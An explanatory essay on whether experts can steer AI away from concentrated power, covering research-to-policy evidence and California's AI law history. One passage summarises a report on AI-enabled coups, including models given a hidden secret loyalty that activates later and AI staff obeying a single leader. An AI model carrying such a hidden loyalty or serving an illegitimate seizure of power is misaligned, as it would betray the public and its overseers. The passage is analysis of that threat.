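# Whether scientists and technologists can steer AI away from concentrated power, and how research reaches policy

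## The question, and what would count as an answer

AI governance covers the laws, institutions, company policies and professional norms that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence (AI). Scientists and engineers take part by advising ministers, drafting rules, and testing AI products and publishing the faults they find. Some work inside AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable models. People in the field disagree about how much this work achieves, most sharply when it concerns power. AI could let a few companies or governments decide a great deal for everyone else. Experts who stay involved might prevent that, or they might mostly contribute their skill and reputation to it.

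Staying involved with a technology is usually called engagement. It means taking part in building, studying, advising on or governing the technology, rather than leaving the field or refusing to work on it.

### The case for engagement

Security technologist Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders open *Scientists Need a Positive Vision for AI* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025), a short essay for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, with a long list of grievances, including deepfakes, deadlier warfare, the exploitation of data workers in poor countries and the tightening hold of the big technology companies. They accept that these problems are real, but worry that because of them the colleagues best placed to guide AI "will view it as a lost cause and sit out that process". Schneier returned to the point at *A Roadmap for Rewiring Democracy in the Age of AI* (Sanders, Schneier and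 Marwick, 2025), a public event at the research institute Data & Society, where he argued that people who see AI only as propaganda, extraction or bias will not be able to steer it.

The essay recommends four tasks for scientists. They should reform the industry by developing ethical norms for AI research and favouring developers who follow them. They should document and publicise harmful uses of AI. They should build and use AI in ways that help the communities they serve. They should also press universities, professional societies and democratic bodies to renew themselves before AI disrupts them. *Will AI Strengthen or Undermine Democracy?*, also by Schneier and Sanders, recommends a similar programme for citizens generally, on the grounds that AI's effects depend on who controls it and how they use it.

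The essay cites two surveys as evidence of the mood. In April 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 56 percent of AI experts, meaning people who had written or presented AI conference papers, expected AI to have positive effects on society. In a 2023 survey of 232 scientists by a centre at Arizona State University, concern about generative AI in daily life outweighed excitement by nearly three to one. The surveys asked different populations different questions two years apart, so the gap between them is only suggestive. More importantly, both measure attitudes, not whether worried scientists withdraw. A worried scientist could just as easily become an auditor or a campaigner. Schneier and Sanders rely on the audiences they have met for evidence of withdrawal.

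The argument holds only if AI's direction is still open, experts have some influence over it, pessimism is what keeps them from using that influence, and the people who steer AI in their absence do worse. Most of the essay is about the pessimism. Its examples of good uses (translation for neglected languages, AI-assisted public deliberation, and protein structure prediction) show that AI can benefit people, which is a separate matter from who controls it. The protein work, for example, shared a Nobel Prize in 2024 and came from Google DeepMind, which is part of one of the largest companies in the world.

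*Algorithmic Optimism, Democratic Reality* (2025), a review of the pair's book *Rewiring Democracy*, makes the related complaint that the book presents democratic uses of AI uncritically before turning to their abuse, and that its guidance on making AI safe for democracy is its shortest part. The weak point in the argument, then, is the assumption that experts can influence people with power. Even if the rest of the argument were right, the advice would fail if, for example, documenting a harm rarely changed what those people did.

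### Concentrated power, and three ways AI could increase it

Power is concentrated when a small group, a company or a government can make decisions for many people with few effective checks. Size alone does not meet that definition. A huge firm that faces strong rivals, courts and regulators has less concentrated power than a small agency whose rulings nobody can appeal.

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs draw on the sociologist Max Weber to define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. They call concentration "extreme" only when AI lets a few actors acquire enough power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the new order then reinforces itself until nobody can contest or reverse it. Much worrying concentration of power does not meet this definition.

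Power is already unequally distributed. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a briefing from a non-profit that gives career advice, reports that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. But no country earns more than a quarter of world income, and no company earns as much as 1 percent.

Deciding whether a check is "effective" takes some judgement. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers a workable test in the document that sets out how Claude should behave. The test is whether an actor gained its power by a process that people widely recognise as fair, whether elections, courts, the press or some other body can hold it to account, and whether it works in the open. As an AI company, Anthropic is an interested party, but outsiders can apply the same test to it. Anthropic also instructs Claude in that document to refuse to help with an illegitimate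 power grab, even if Anthropic asks.

AI could concentrate power through markets. Nvidia took 83 percent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, according to Stead and Hobbs. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. A company that controls something governments and industries cannot do without can dictate terms to them. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, includes a warning that decisions in a handful of boardrooms could shape AI's path worldwide. Angelo (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, reported that the head of Anthropic was also uneasy about how power in the industry had concentrated "overnight" and by accident.

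The market for the models themselves looks healthier. *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 OECD brief, tracks which developers offer the best performance available at a given price. The number of these developers rose from two to eight in three years, and each typically stays in the group for only months. Prices, adjusted for quality, fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026. Customers therefore have real choice among models, but much less choice about whose chips and data centres the models run on. The OECD also warns that developers could give favoured firms selective access to their most capable systems. Competition on price doesn't give the public any say in what AI is for, and it doesn't prevent all eight developers from selling to the same secret police.

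The state is another route to concentrated power. Governments have long been able to collect more phone records and camera footage than their staff could look at, and AI removes much of that limit. In Next Big Idea Club's *Democracy 2.0*, Schneier and Sanders point out that new leaders find it hard to impose their will on a large civil service, while an executive can easily change the instructions of an AI model that does the civil service's work. Voters might like a government that can carry out its programme, but the resistance that slows lawful reforms also slows unlawful orders, and automation removes it in both cases.

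Then there is the possibility that rulers stop needing people. Anyone who wanted to seize power illegitimately has so far required soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies and citizens to comply, and when enough of them refused, the attempt failed. Anthropic calls these people the "many hands", and asks Claude to think of itself as one of them. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worked through how the check could disappear in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research group Forethought. They describe three dangers:

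- A head of state or a company's chief could replace human staff with AI systems that obey that one leader, so that nobody remains who might balk.
- Someone with access to a model's training could give it a secret loyalty, which would stay hidden while armies and ministries adopted the model and come into play later.
- A few people could have sole access to systems far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or weapons design.

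*New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar's summary of a later piece on the same risk, adds that automation lowers the value of human labour and gives small groups large AI workforces. Stead and Hobbs call this human redundancy, and note that a version of it applies within companies, where chief executives have always needed the support of boards and senior managers.

Nobody has yet carried out a coup of this kind, so the argument rests on reasoning about how one would work and on the history of failed coups. The argument also complicates the case for engagement, because AI researchers are among the people whose cooperation AI could make unnecessary. Their leverage depends on the labs needing them, and the labs are trying to automate research too.

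### Stay, leave, or doubt that it matters

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways an unhappy customer, employee or citizen can respond. They can exit, by buying elsewhere, resigning or emigrating, or they can use voice, which means staying and trying to change things through complaint, argument, organising or protest. Exit is quick but reveals little about what went wrong. Voice is more informative but takes time and effort, so Hirschman at first expected people to choose exit unless loyalty held them back. He later decided he had underrated voice, because the effort of speaking up can stop being a burden and become something people value in itself.

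Exit can weaken voice, because the people who leave first are often the ones who cared most and would have complained loudest. In Hirschman's original case, the Nigerian railway went on performing badly as customers moved their freight to lorries, which rid it of its most troublesome critics. But the option to leave also strengthens a complaint by adding an implied threat, and without that option the complaint is easy to ignore. Hirschman also saw that an organisation can neutralise dissenters by giving them an official role. The official doubter gets a seat in the meeting, everyone knows in advance what the doubter will say, and the policy goes ahead. Resignations at AI labs are exit, an open letter from staff is voice, and a resignation with a public statement is a bit of both.

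Advocates of engagement hope to influence AI's development by speaking up. In *All Watched Over* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, worries that concentrated power could be AI's "default path". Like the advocates of engagement, he argues that people who refuse to engage with the technology, or to admit what it can do, make themselves less relevant to its progress.

Some people refuse to contribute on moral grounds, and for them whether refusal works is secondary. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, gave the classic statement of this view in 1947, in an open letter declining to send one of his wartime papers to a researcher at an aircraft company. He argued that guided missiles could only serve to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately, and that a scientist who supplies the knowledge shares responsibility for its use. The case for refusal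 can also be strategic. *Artificial Power*, a 2025 report from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, provides the main premise: AI is "fundamentally about concentration of power in the hands of Big Tech", and nobody can hold the industry to account without first contending with the power of those firms. The institute is not telling anyone to quit, but if it is right about what AI is for, skilled and well-meaning work inside the firms adds to the problem.

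A third camp thinks this dispute doesn't matter, because institutions and incentives decide the outcome. One variant holds that only the officials who take the final decisions matter. The boldest statement comes from Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. In *The future of AI is already written*, they argue that AI agents able to replace human workers will inevitably arrive, because they will be so much more useful than tools that merely assist. They say "the only real choice" is whether to hasten the change or wait for others to start it. They argue that separate societies develop in similar ways, citing the Aztecs and the Spanish, who both arrived at irrigation, currency, monumental building and standing armies despite having no contact for over 10,000 years. They grant that societies have held back nuclear energy, but reply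 that coal and gas could take its place, whereas nuclear weapons had no substitute and states built them anyway.

In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago answers Mechanize nearly line by line. The Aztecs knew the wheel and used it on children's toys, but never for transport. Renewable energy was uncompetitive for decades until governments and investors deliberately kept it alive. Drago says AI talent is so scarce that Meta offered a billion dollars to a single researcher, who declined. Researchers that scarce must have some influence over what the industry builds. Drago also notes that Mechanize is recruiting, which is odd if the company thinks the outcome is fixed.

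The examples of steering are good, and they seem to refute the strongest version of the thesis, that nobody's choices affect even the order of inventions. The talent argument supports leaving as much as it supports engagement, because if researchers are that scarce, their departure hurts as much as their advice helps. That scarcity may also end, for the reason already given about automated research.

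Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that debates about whether AI can be steered are fundamentally philosophical disagreements about how technology changes over time, and that the material facts do not decide them. That seems right about the question in its most general form. But whether a technology arrives is a separate question from who controls it. Even if full automation were certain, it would remain open who owned the machines and what courts or legislatures could make the owners do. Those narrower questions depend on decisions by particular people, and evidence can help answer them.

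### Five steps from an expert to an effect

If a researcher found that a welfare ministry's fraud-detection model wrongly flagged disabled claimants, "the research had an impact" could mean any of five things.

| Step | In the example | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Officials meet the researcher or read the paper | Diaries, meeting records, a citation in a government document |
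| Changed belief | They now think the model is unreliable, and did not before | Private notes, testimony, a shift between drafts |
| Changed decision | The minister suspends the model | The order itself, a vote, a contract amendment |
| Changed use | Caseworkers stop acting on the model's scores | Audits, purchasing records, claimants' outcomes |
| Lasting change | The ministry still does without such a model after the next election or budget crisis | The same checks, years later |

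Success at one step does not guarantee success at the next. Officials can read a paper and dismiss it. They can believe it and still keep the model because the treasury wants the savings. The ministry can suspend the model and then buy a near-copy from another vendor. Steps can also be skipped, since a minister who thinks the researcher is wrong may still back down to avoid a scandal. Decisions made that way are probably easier to reverse once press attention fades.

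Experts and their employers tend to have good records of their access to policymakers and poor records of what happened afterward. Evidence that a meeting took place shows only that the experts had access, however senior the people they met.

Even a lasting change of use may leave power where it was. If a company withdraws a surveillance product because its chief executive has had a change of heart, the chief executive can still reverse that decision alone. A law requiring a court's approval would add a check. So assessing a case means examining the five steps and also whether anyone outside the small group gained the ability to say no.

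### What would have happened anyway

The counterfactual effect of a person, paper or protest is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened, which is the main difficulty with most claims of influence.

When employees protest against a contract and the company drops it three months later, the protest may have caused the retreat, or a newspaper exposé may have caused both. Managers may also have already decided to leave an unprofitable line of work and used the protest as a convenient time to announce it. Employees may be more likely to organise where they sense that the company is wavering. Campaigners also retell the victories and forget the petitions that failed, which makes the evidence harder to judge.

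In an example with invented numbers, forty AI companies each hold a contract to supply surveillance software to a police force. Employees at twenty of them petition against the contract, and within a year thirteen of those companies drop it. Four of the twenty companies without a petition also drop theirs. The petitions appear to have raised the share of companies dropping the contract from 20 percent to 65 percent. But employees mostly petitioned where the contract was small, and small contracts are easier to give up, so contract size may explain some or all of the difference.

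| Companies that dropped the contract | With a petition | Without a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Small contracts | 12 of 16 (75%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| Large contracts | 1 of 4 (25%) | 2 of 16 (12.5%) |
| All contracts | 13 of 20 (65%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |

The rates in the right-hand column give an estimate of how many petitioned companies would have dropped their contracts without a petition. Fifty percent of sixteen is 8 and 12.5 percent of four is 0.5, for a total of 8.5. Thirteen actually dropped their contracts, so the petitions account for 4.5 of them, or 22.5 percentage points, which is half the apparent effect. If petitions never backfire, the chance that any one of the thirteen would have kept its contract without the petition is 4.5/13, or about 35 percent.

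That is still only a changed decision. If the police find another supplier in two out of three cases, the 4.5 contracts translate into only 1.5 police forces that go without the software.

The estimate is also fragile. It assumes that contract size is the only relevant difference between the two groups, and it depends on just four companies with small contracts and no petition. If three of those four, rather than two, had dropped their contracts, the estimated effect would fall from 4.5 companies to 0.5.

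Real cases seldom offer even this much to compare. Historians and political scientists mostly work from a single case and look for evidence that one explanation predicts and its rivals do not. A memo showing that managers planned to renew the contract the week before the protest is strong evidence that the protest changed their decision, while one showing that they already planned to drop it is about equally strong evidence against that. It also helps to know what similar companies did when they faced the same headlines but no protest.

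The effect of protest can also be underestimated. In the invented example, executives at the companies without petitions may have watched the others and dropped their own contracts to avoid trouble, which would make the petitions look less effective than they were. Some companies may never bid for such a contract because they expect their staff to revolt, and that influence leaves almost no record because no protest takes place.

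## How often research changes a public decision

Of the ways experts can influence people in power, informing officials through research has the best evidence behind it. Thousands of town governments face similar decisions, so researchers can randomly choose which of them to tell about a study and then compare the two groups. This largely shows what would have happened without the study. But the best of these experiments concern small matters such as reminder letters. On bigger questions, much of the evidence comes from counting how often policy documents cite research, and a citation is only weak evidence that the research changed a decision.

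### What officials do with research

It is hard to define what counts as using research. The National Academies' *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) points out that a CIA psychologist studying how teenagers become terrorists and an economist planning a trial of class sizes need very different things from research. Carol Weiss, a sociologist who had worked extensively with the US government, distinguished seven meanings of research use in a 1979 article, which AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* summarises.

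In the problem-solving account, an official who lacks information needed for a decision gets it from a study and acts on it. For example, a trial's results might determine whether a health ministry buys a vaccine. Many researchers think research influences policy this way, but Weiss thought this required an unusual combination of circumstances.

Weiss thought research more often influences policy through a slower process, which she called enlightenment. Ideas from many studies gradually reach officials through newspapers, advisers and conversation, until people take for granted something that hardly anyone believed twenty years earlier. The officials themselves often cannot name a single study. In *Carrie Conaway recommends Research for policy's sake*, Conaway highlights Weiss's earlier observation that officials use research more to understand a problem than to find its solution. Conaway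 thinks this is far more common than direct application. This kind of influence is also very hard to credit to any particular researcher. Weiss warned that bad research spreads this way as easily as good research.

Officials also use research to defend positions they already hold for reasons of ideology or interest, choosing whichever study supports them. Ministers under pressure commission studies so they can say the matter is under review. In the William T. Grant Foundation's *Fresh Insights on Measuring Research Use*, policymakers describe asking questions about research to embarrass opponents or discredit their evidence, and using research to reach compromises on charged issues.

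Research used as ammunition has almost no effect on the views of the person who uses it, whose mind was already made up. But it can change the decision if a committee is split and a good study wins over undecided members. Weiss considered this use legitimate so long as all sides had access to the research and nobody distorted it. That access is hard to secure where power is concentrated, because a company or agency that holds all the data can decide what evidence its critics can use.

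The political scientist John Kingdon added an account of timing in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on interviews with people working on health and transport policy in Washington. He described problems, proposals and politics as streams that mostly run separately. Specialists refine their proposals for years, whether or not anyone in power is interested. Then a disaster, an election or a change of mood briefly opens what Kingdon called a policy window, during which a prepared proposal can be adopted. California's 2025 AI safety law, which followed a veto and then an expert report, looks like an example.

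If Kingdon is right, a paper can look useless for a decade and then supply the text of a law, so a study that follows up after two years will miss some of the effect. Credit also becomes harder to assign, because specialists with a ready proposal often have rivals with a similar one, who might have got their version adopted if the first group had not been involved.

### Brazilian mayors and the reminder letter

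The best test of the problem-solving account comes from Brazil, where elected mayors personally control much of local policy. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues ran two experiments covering 2,150 municipalities in total. They worked with a national confederation that trains mayors and lobbies for them.

The smaller experiment tested whether officials want research and believe it. The participants were 764 officials from 579 municipalities, about half of them mayors, who each spent half an hour on a tablet during breaks at the confederation's meetings. They guessed how much an early-childhood programme would raise children's test scores in their own town. They held tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States, and could then give some up to learn what a real study had found. On average they were willing to give up tickets worth about $36. The researchers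 let most participants have the findings without giving up any tickets, so that they could also observe how the less eager ones reacted.

Officials moved on average about a third of the way from their first guess toward the study's result. As a formula:

new estimate = (1 − w) × old estimate + w × study result

The weight an official gives the study, w, averaged about one third. Around a quarter of participants did not change their view at all. Hjort and colleagues found no general tendency to accept only results that fitted what people already thought, which is more encouraging than many accounts of politicians suggest.

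The officials were worse at telling strong evidence from weak. Under some standard assumptions, the ratio w/(1 − w) should rise in proportion to the number of people in the study. A study from Colombia had 1,420 participants and one from Jamaica had 130, so the ratio should have been about 11 times as large for the Colombian study, but it was 1.8 times as large. The comparison does not show whether the officials trusted the small study too much or the large one too little.

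All of this took minutes, and the participants gave up only tickets. The larger experiment measured what municipalities did. Its subjects were 1,818 mayors at a convention for newly elected and re-elected mayors in late 2016. Hjort and colleagues randomly chose 881 of them and invited them by email and text message to a 45-minute session on raising local tax revenue. A Brazilian instructor explained what an impact evaluation is, showed a template for a letter reminding people to pay their taxes, and presented trials in which such letters had worked. In Peru, for example, simple reminders had raised compliance by 10 percent. The other 937 mayors got no invitation. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned each municipality's mayor and tax staff to ask whether it sent reminders. They reached somebody in 81 percent of municipalities.

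| | Invited | Not invited |
|---|---|---|
| Municipalities | 881 | 937 |
| Mayors who attended the session | 37.9% | under 1% |
| Municipalities using reminders afterward | about 36% (calculated) | 31.7% |

The headline result is that the session raised the use of reminders by 10.3 percentage points. That is the effect of attending, which is not the same as the effect of being invited. Hjort and colleagues could not simply compare mayors who came with mayors who stayed away, since younger and college-educated mayors were likelier to come and might have adopted the letters anyway. Instead they compared everyone they had invited with everyone they had not, and scaled up the difference on the assumption that an invitation had no effect on mayors who ignored it:

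effect of attending = effect of invitation ÷ difference in attendance

Multiplying the 10.3-point effect of attending by the difference in attendance, about 37 percentage points, gives an effect of invitation of roughly 4 points. The smaller figure is probably more useful to researchers planning outreach, because they cannot make the officials they invite attend. Out of a hundred invited mayors, about 38 attended and about four changed what their municipality did as a result.

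Neither figure is precise. The 10.3-point estimate has a standard error of 5.3 points, so its 95 percent confidence interval runs from just below zero to about 21, which makes it borderline by the usual standard of statistical significance. The estimate hardly changes when the researchers use only the tax officials' answers, which gives some reassurance that mayors were not just saying what the researchers wanted to hear.

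Even if we take the result at face value, most of the mayors who attended the session did not send reminder letters, although the letters were cheap and expected to bring in money. If attendees would otherwise have used reminders at the same rate as the uninvited group, then of every hundred, about 32 would have sent them anyway, ten sent them because of the session, and 58 did not send them.

It is also unclear how much of the effect was due to research. Attending the session did make the beliefs of both mayors and their tax staff more accurate. Respondents in the uninvited group missed the 12 percent effect quoted in the session by about 7 points on average, and attending cut that error by about a fifth. But Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation without evidence might have worked as well. If so, the experiment measured how much influence credible experts have at a trusted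 convention, rather than the influence of research. Of the five steps from access to lasting change, the trial provides good evidence on belief and fair evidence on decisions. Its evidence on use comes only from the officials' own reports, and nobody could observe whether more people paid their taxes.

### American cities that dropped what worked

The mayors in Brazil heard about other people's research, but governments might act more readily on experiments they had helped design and run on their own residents. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) tested this by following up 73 randomised trials that 30 US cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies behavioural science to public services. In 21 of the trials, the city reworked a message it already sent. For example, some residents got the usual letter about an unpaid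 fine and others got a clearer one. The other 52 trials tested a new message. On average, the tested messages raised the response rate by 1.9 percentage points, from a base of about 15 percent.

Conditions were close to ideal, since city staff had helped write the messages, lawyers and communications teams had cleared them, and the team reported the results in plain language. Two to six years later, cities had adopted the tested message in 20 of the 73 cases (27 percent).

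The quality of the evidence seemed to make little difference. Cities adopted 30 percent of the messages that had produced a statistically significant improvement and 25 percent of those that had not. Adoption depended more on whether the city had already been sending some version of the message before the trial. It was 67 percent if the city had and 12 percent if it had not. DellaVigna and colleagues had asked 118 researchers, government workers and others to predict the results, and their average prediction for this 55-point gap was 11 points.

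The percentages that DellaVigna and colleagues report are enough to work out the number of trials in each group:

| Result of the trial | City already sent such a message | New message | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant improvement | 9 of 10 (90%) | 1 of 23 (4%) | 10 of 33 (30%) |
| No significant improvement | 5 of 11 (45%) | 5 of 29 (17%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |
| All trials | 14 of 21 (67%) | 6 of 52 (12%) | 20 of 73 (27%) |

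Evidence did make some difference where a city already sent a letter every year. There, a good trial result doubled the chance that the city kept the better wording, which is how evidence-based government should work, although the groups are small. Where the trial had created a new message, a good result had no visible effect, and in almost every case the city stopped sending anything.

DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this to organisational inertia. Somebody already has the job of sending the annual letter, and changing its wording is easy, whereas a new letter needs a person, a budget line and a place in the calendar. They ruled out postage as the main reason because the gap was just as wide for emails, and they ruled out differences in how well cities are run because the gap also appeared between trials within the same city. When they asked city staff what would have helped, the most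 popular answer was for leaders to make adoption a priority, and the least popular were stronger evidence and reminders.

A rate of 27 percent is not unusually low. DellaVigna and colleagues compare it with the results of two other studies. In one, 24 percent of 41 innovations funded by the US aid agency reached more than a million people. In the other, 54 percent of 633 policy experiments in China led to national programmes. They also reanalysed the Brazilian data and found signs that the session had worked better on municipalities that already sent letters, although another model fits those data about as well.

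Weiss would have looked for a looser kind of influence, and the trials may have had some. In 22 percent of cases, city staff said the trial had inspired further experiments or a similar message for another purpose. This was more common after trials with significant results. The evidence is suggestive at best, because it comes only from what staff volunteered in conversation.

### What a policy citation records

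Experiments like these cover a handful of policies. To study research as a whole, scholars count policy citations, meaning references to research papers in government, parliamentary or think-tank documents. Most use Overton, a database that collects such documents from around the world and extracts their references.

Fang, Dudek and colleagues (2024), in *Science cited in policy documents*, checked 18,343,140 papers published between 2010 and 2019 against Overton, a database of policy documents, and found that policy documents had cited 3.9 percent of them. The rate was 12.34 percent in the social sciences and humanities, 5.72 percent in biomedicine and health, 0.93 percent in mathematics and computer science, and 0.62 percent in the physical sciences and engineering, the lowest rate of any field. *How relevant is climate change research for climate change policy?* (2022), which used a different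 index of papers and covered a longer period, found an overall rate of nearly 5 percent.

The figure for computer science, about one paper in a hundred, is a poor estimate of the chance that an AI researcher who writes for policymakers will reach them. Most papers in mathematics and computing cover topics such as faster algorithms, on which no government has a policy. The count also stops in June 2020, before the recent surge of government interest in AI, and it leaves out papers without a digital identifier and many of computer scientists' preprints. Recent papers in every field had little time to attract citations. Policy documents had cited 6.47 percent of the papers from 2010 but only 0.78 percent of those from 2019.

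The rate also depends heavily on which documents a database holds. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (Murat, Fang and colleagues, 2026) mentions two earlier rates, 0.32 and 1.12 percent, from a different database. In its own study of 17.5 million documents in Overton, only 7.7 percent contained any reference to scholarly work. Governments do most of their business in documents without citations. For example, a municipality that adopted the Brazilian reminder letters because of six published trials would have produced a tax letter that cites nothing, so citation counts would miss the best-documented effect of research on policy.

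The opposite error, treating a citation as proof of influence, is at least as common. In the earlier example of the welfare ministry's fraud-detection model, a ministerial order suspending the model might cite the researcher's paper. So might a consultant's report dismissing the paper's methods, a think tank's long list of background reading, or a review that the ministry commissioned to put off a decision. Each would count as one citation. A citation shows only that the paper reached somebody, who may have had no part in the decision.

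*Sci2Pol* (Wu, Furnas and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough indication that most citations of research in policy documents are incidental. The team wanted examples of policy documents that explained a particular scientific paper, to train AI models to write such documents. They started with 140,000 pairs of papers and documents citing them, kept only documents that cited no more than three papers, and had an AI model pick out those centred on the paired paper, which left 639. Because they were selecting for quality, this is not an estimate of how often research is central to a document, but it does suggest that raw citation counts overstate the influence of research.

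A somewhat better measure is whether later policy documents cite the document that cited the research. *The Selective Use of Physics Knowledge in Policy* (Lee and Yoon, 2026) applied both measures to physics. Policy documents drew disproportionately on broad, interdisciplinary work, but reports that cited such work were cited no more often by later documents than other reports were. Research that gets into policy documents more easily therefore does not necessarily spread further through them. Even the second measure does not show whether any decision changed.

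### Different parties, different papers

Citation counts are more informative about who uses research, and in the US they differ widely by political leaning. *Partisan Disparities in the Use of Science in Policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2024; a working paper published in *Science* the following year) examined congressional committee documents since 1995 and publications from 121 think tanks with a clear ideological leaning. The share of documents citing any science rose from about 5 percent in 1995 to nearly 30 percent in 2020. But documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from Republican-controlled ones, and left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite it as right-leaning ones.

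The gap remained when Furnas and colleagues compared documents on very similar subjects, so the parties' work on different issues cannot fully explain it. They also found that when control of a committee switched from Republicans to Democrats, the committee made on average 188 more citations to science in the next congressional term. The supply of research did not jump when the chairmanship changed, so the extra citations must have come from demand. This makes it less likely that scientists could fix the problem by producing more evidence or explaining it better.

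Trust may be part of the reason. In a survey of about 3,500 US political elites and public servants, 96 percent of Democrats trusted scientists at least partially to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, compared with 63.7 percent of Republicans. In Northwestern University's *Science is used differently by policymakers in different parties*, Wang worries that each side may be selecting research to support what it already believes, which is the use of research Weiss described as ammunition.

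The two political sides rarely cite the same research. In *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, Furnas and Wang (2026) found that both sides had cited just 6.7 percent of the nearly 200,000 papers cited in congressional and think-tank documents. Most papers get few citations, which can all come from one side by chance. To allow for this, Furnas and Wang shuffled the party labels at random while keeping the number of citations to each paper the same. The shuffled data had an overlap of about 14 percent, so the real overlap is a little under half of what it would be if party made no difference. In computer science, the overlap was 20 to 25 percent of the expected level, among the lowest of any field.

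Furnas and Wang assigned each committee document to a "side" based on which party held the majority in that chamber, so a paper cited by a Democratic witness at a Republican-run hearing counts as a Republican citation. Furnas told Kellogg Insight, in *Divided in Politics, United in Science?* (2026), that when both sides cite a paper, one may sometimes do so with approval and the other with disapproval.

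Still, scientists cite the shared papers far more often than other papers in the same field, and think-tank documents that draw on them get 36.9 percent more citations from later policy documents. Furnas and Wang note that this is a correlation. A field's most famous papers would probably attract both parties and careful analysts anyway. The overlap is concentrated in subjects such as drug pricing and public finance, and sparse in subjects such as inequality and environmental governance. Much research on who gains power from AI is probably more like the second group.

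### Rules that take power from someone

Reminder letters were a sensible choice for an experiment because hardly anyone objects to them. They cost little, they raise revenue for the official who approves them, and the people who lose out are late taxpayers, who have no lobby. Hjort and colleagues chose them partly for these reasons, and warn that better beliefs may be less likely to lead to action when a policy is expensive or politically sensitive. DellaVigna and colleagues make a similar point about their letters and emails. A law that lets a court block a surveillance programme, or an outside auditor inspect a company's AI models, takes power from the government or the company, which may oppose it.

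Invented numbers and the updating formula from the Brazilian experiment illustrate the difference. Suppose a mayor will send reminder letters only if they raise payments by at least 6 percent. The mayor expects 4 percent, reads a study that found 12, and moves a third of the way toward it, to 6.7. That is enough for the mayor to send the letters. Now suppose an interior minister is considering whether to require police to get a court's permission before using facial recognition on a crowd. The minister expects the rule to reduce wrongful arrests by 4 percent, reads a study that found 12, and also arrives at 6.7. But the rule would end the minister's freedom to act alone, which the minister would accept only for a 30 percent reduction. Both officials revised their estimates by the same amount, but only the mayor's decision changed. A larger or better study with the same result would not help,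 because even a minister who believed it completely would expect only a 12 percent reduction.

Accurate information can even make things worse. A study showing that facial recognition reliably identifies protest organisers gives some people a reason to ban the technology and others a reason to buy it. With tax letters, the researchers and the mayors shared a goal, and the only question was whether the letters achieved it. When people disagree about who should be allowed to decide, they may have no shared goal that evidence could help them reach.

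People who stand to lose from a rule can also fight it. A company facing mandatory audits can commission its own research, question its critics' methods and offer legislators a weaker alternative. The Brazilian mayors faced no such opposition. Many rules that limit power also need a new routine, such as processing applications and carrying out inspections, and the American cities mostly failed to keep up a new routine even when it only involved sending an email. An agency that resents its new inspectors has a reason besides inertia to let the inspections lapse.

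However, the person who would lose power often doesn't make the final decision. Legislatures can bind ministers, and courts can overrule them. A study that fails to persuade a minister may still persuade a judge, or give an opposition party an argument that wins over a few wavering members. Neither experiment tested anything like this. Hjort and colleagues point out that their experiment also missed less direct channels, such as informing citizens or gradually changing how people think. Weiss believed that research had most of its influence through these less direct channels.

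The stakes also differ. Four extra municipalities per hundred invitations is a modest gain when the policy is a tax letter, but a much smaller chance of success could justify years of work on a law that binds every police force in a country. Nobody can measure that chance the way Hjort and colleagues measured theirs, because a country has one national legislature, it may vote on such a law once in a decade, and researchers can't decide at random whether its members hear the evidence.

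## How expert proposals become AI law

Comparing a law's drafts with the advice that legislators received shows which parts of the advice survived. California's AI safety law has an unusually full paper trail: a bill that the governor vetoed, a report that the governor then asked experts to write, and several versions of a second bill. One measure, the amount of computing used to train a model, can also be traced through rules in Washington, Brussels and Sacramento.

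### A veto, a report and a second bill

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which covered AI models that took more than 10^26 calculations and more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required their developers to adopt safety protocols before training, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A new state board would have overseen these requirements.

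California's legislature passed SB 1047, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected to regulating models by their size and cost, since a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous. He wanted rules informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI. Senator Scott Wiener's office replied that leading AI experts had helped write the bill, and rejected any suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis.

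Newsom asked three people to lead an expert working group: Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at Berkeley. The group published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 comments, and released the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), that June. The report took no position on any bill. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies disclose what they know about their models and outsiders can check it.

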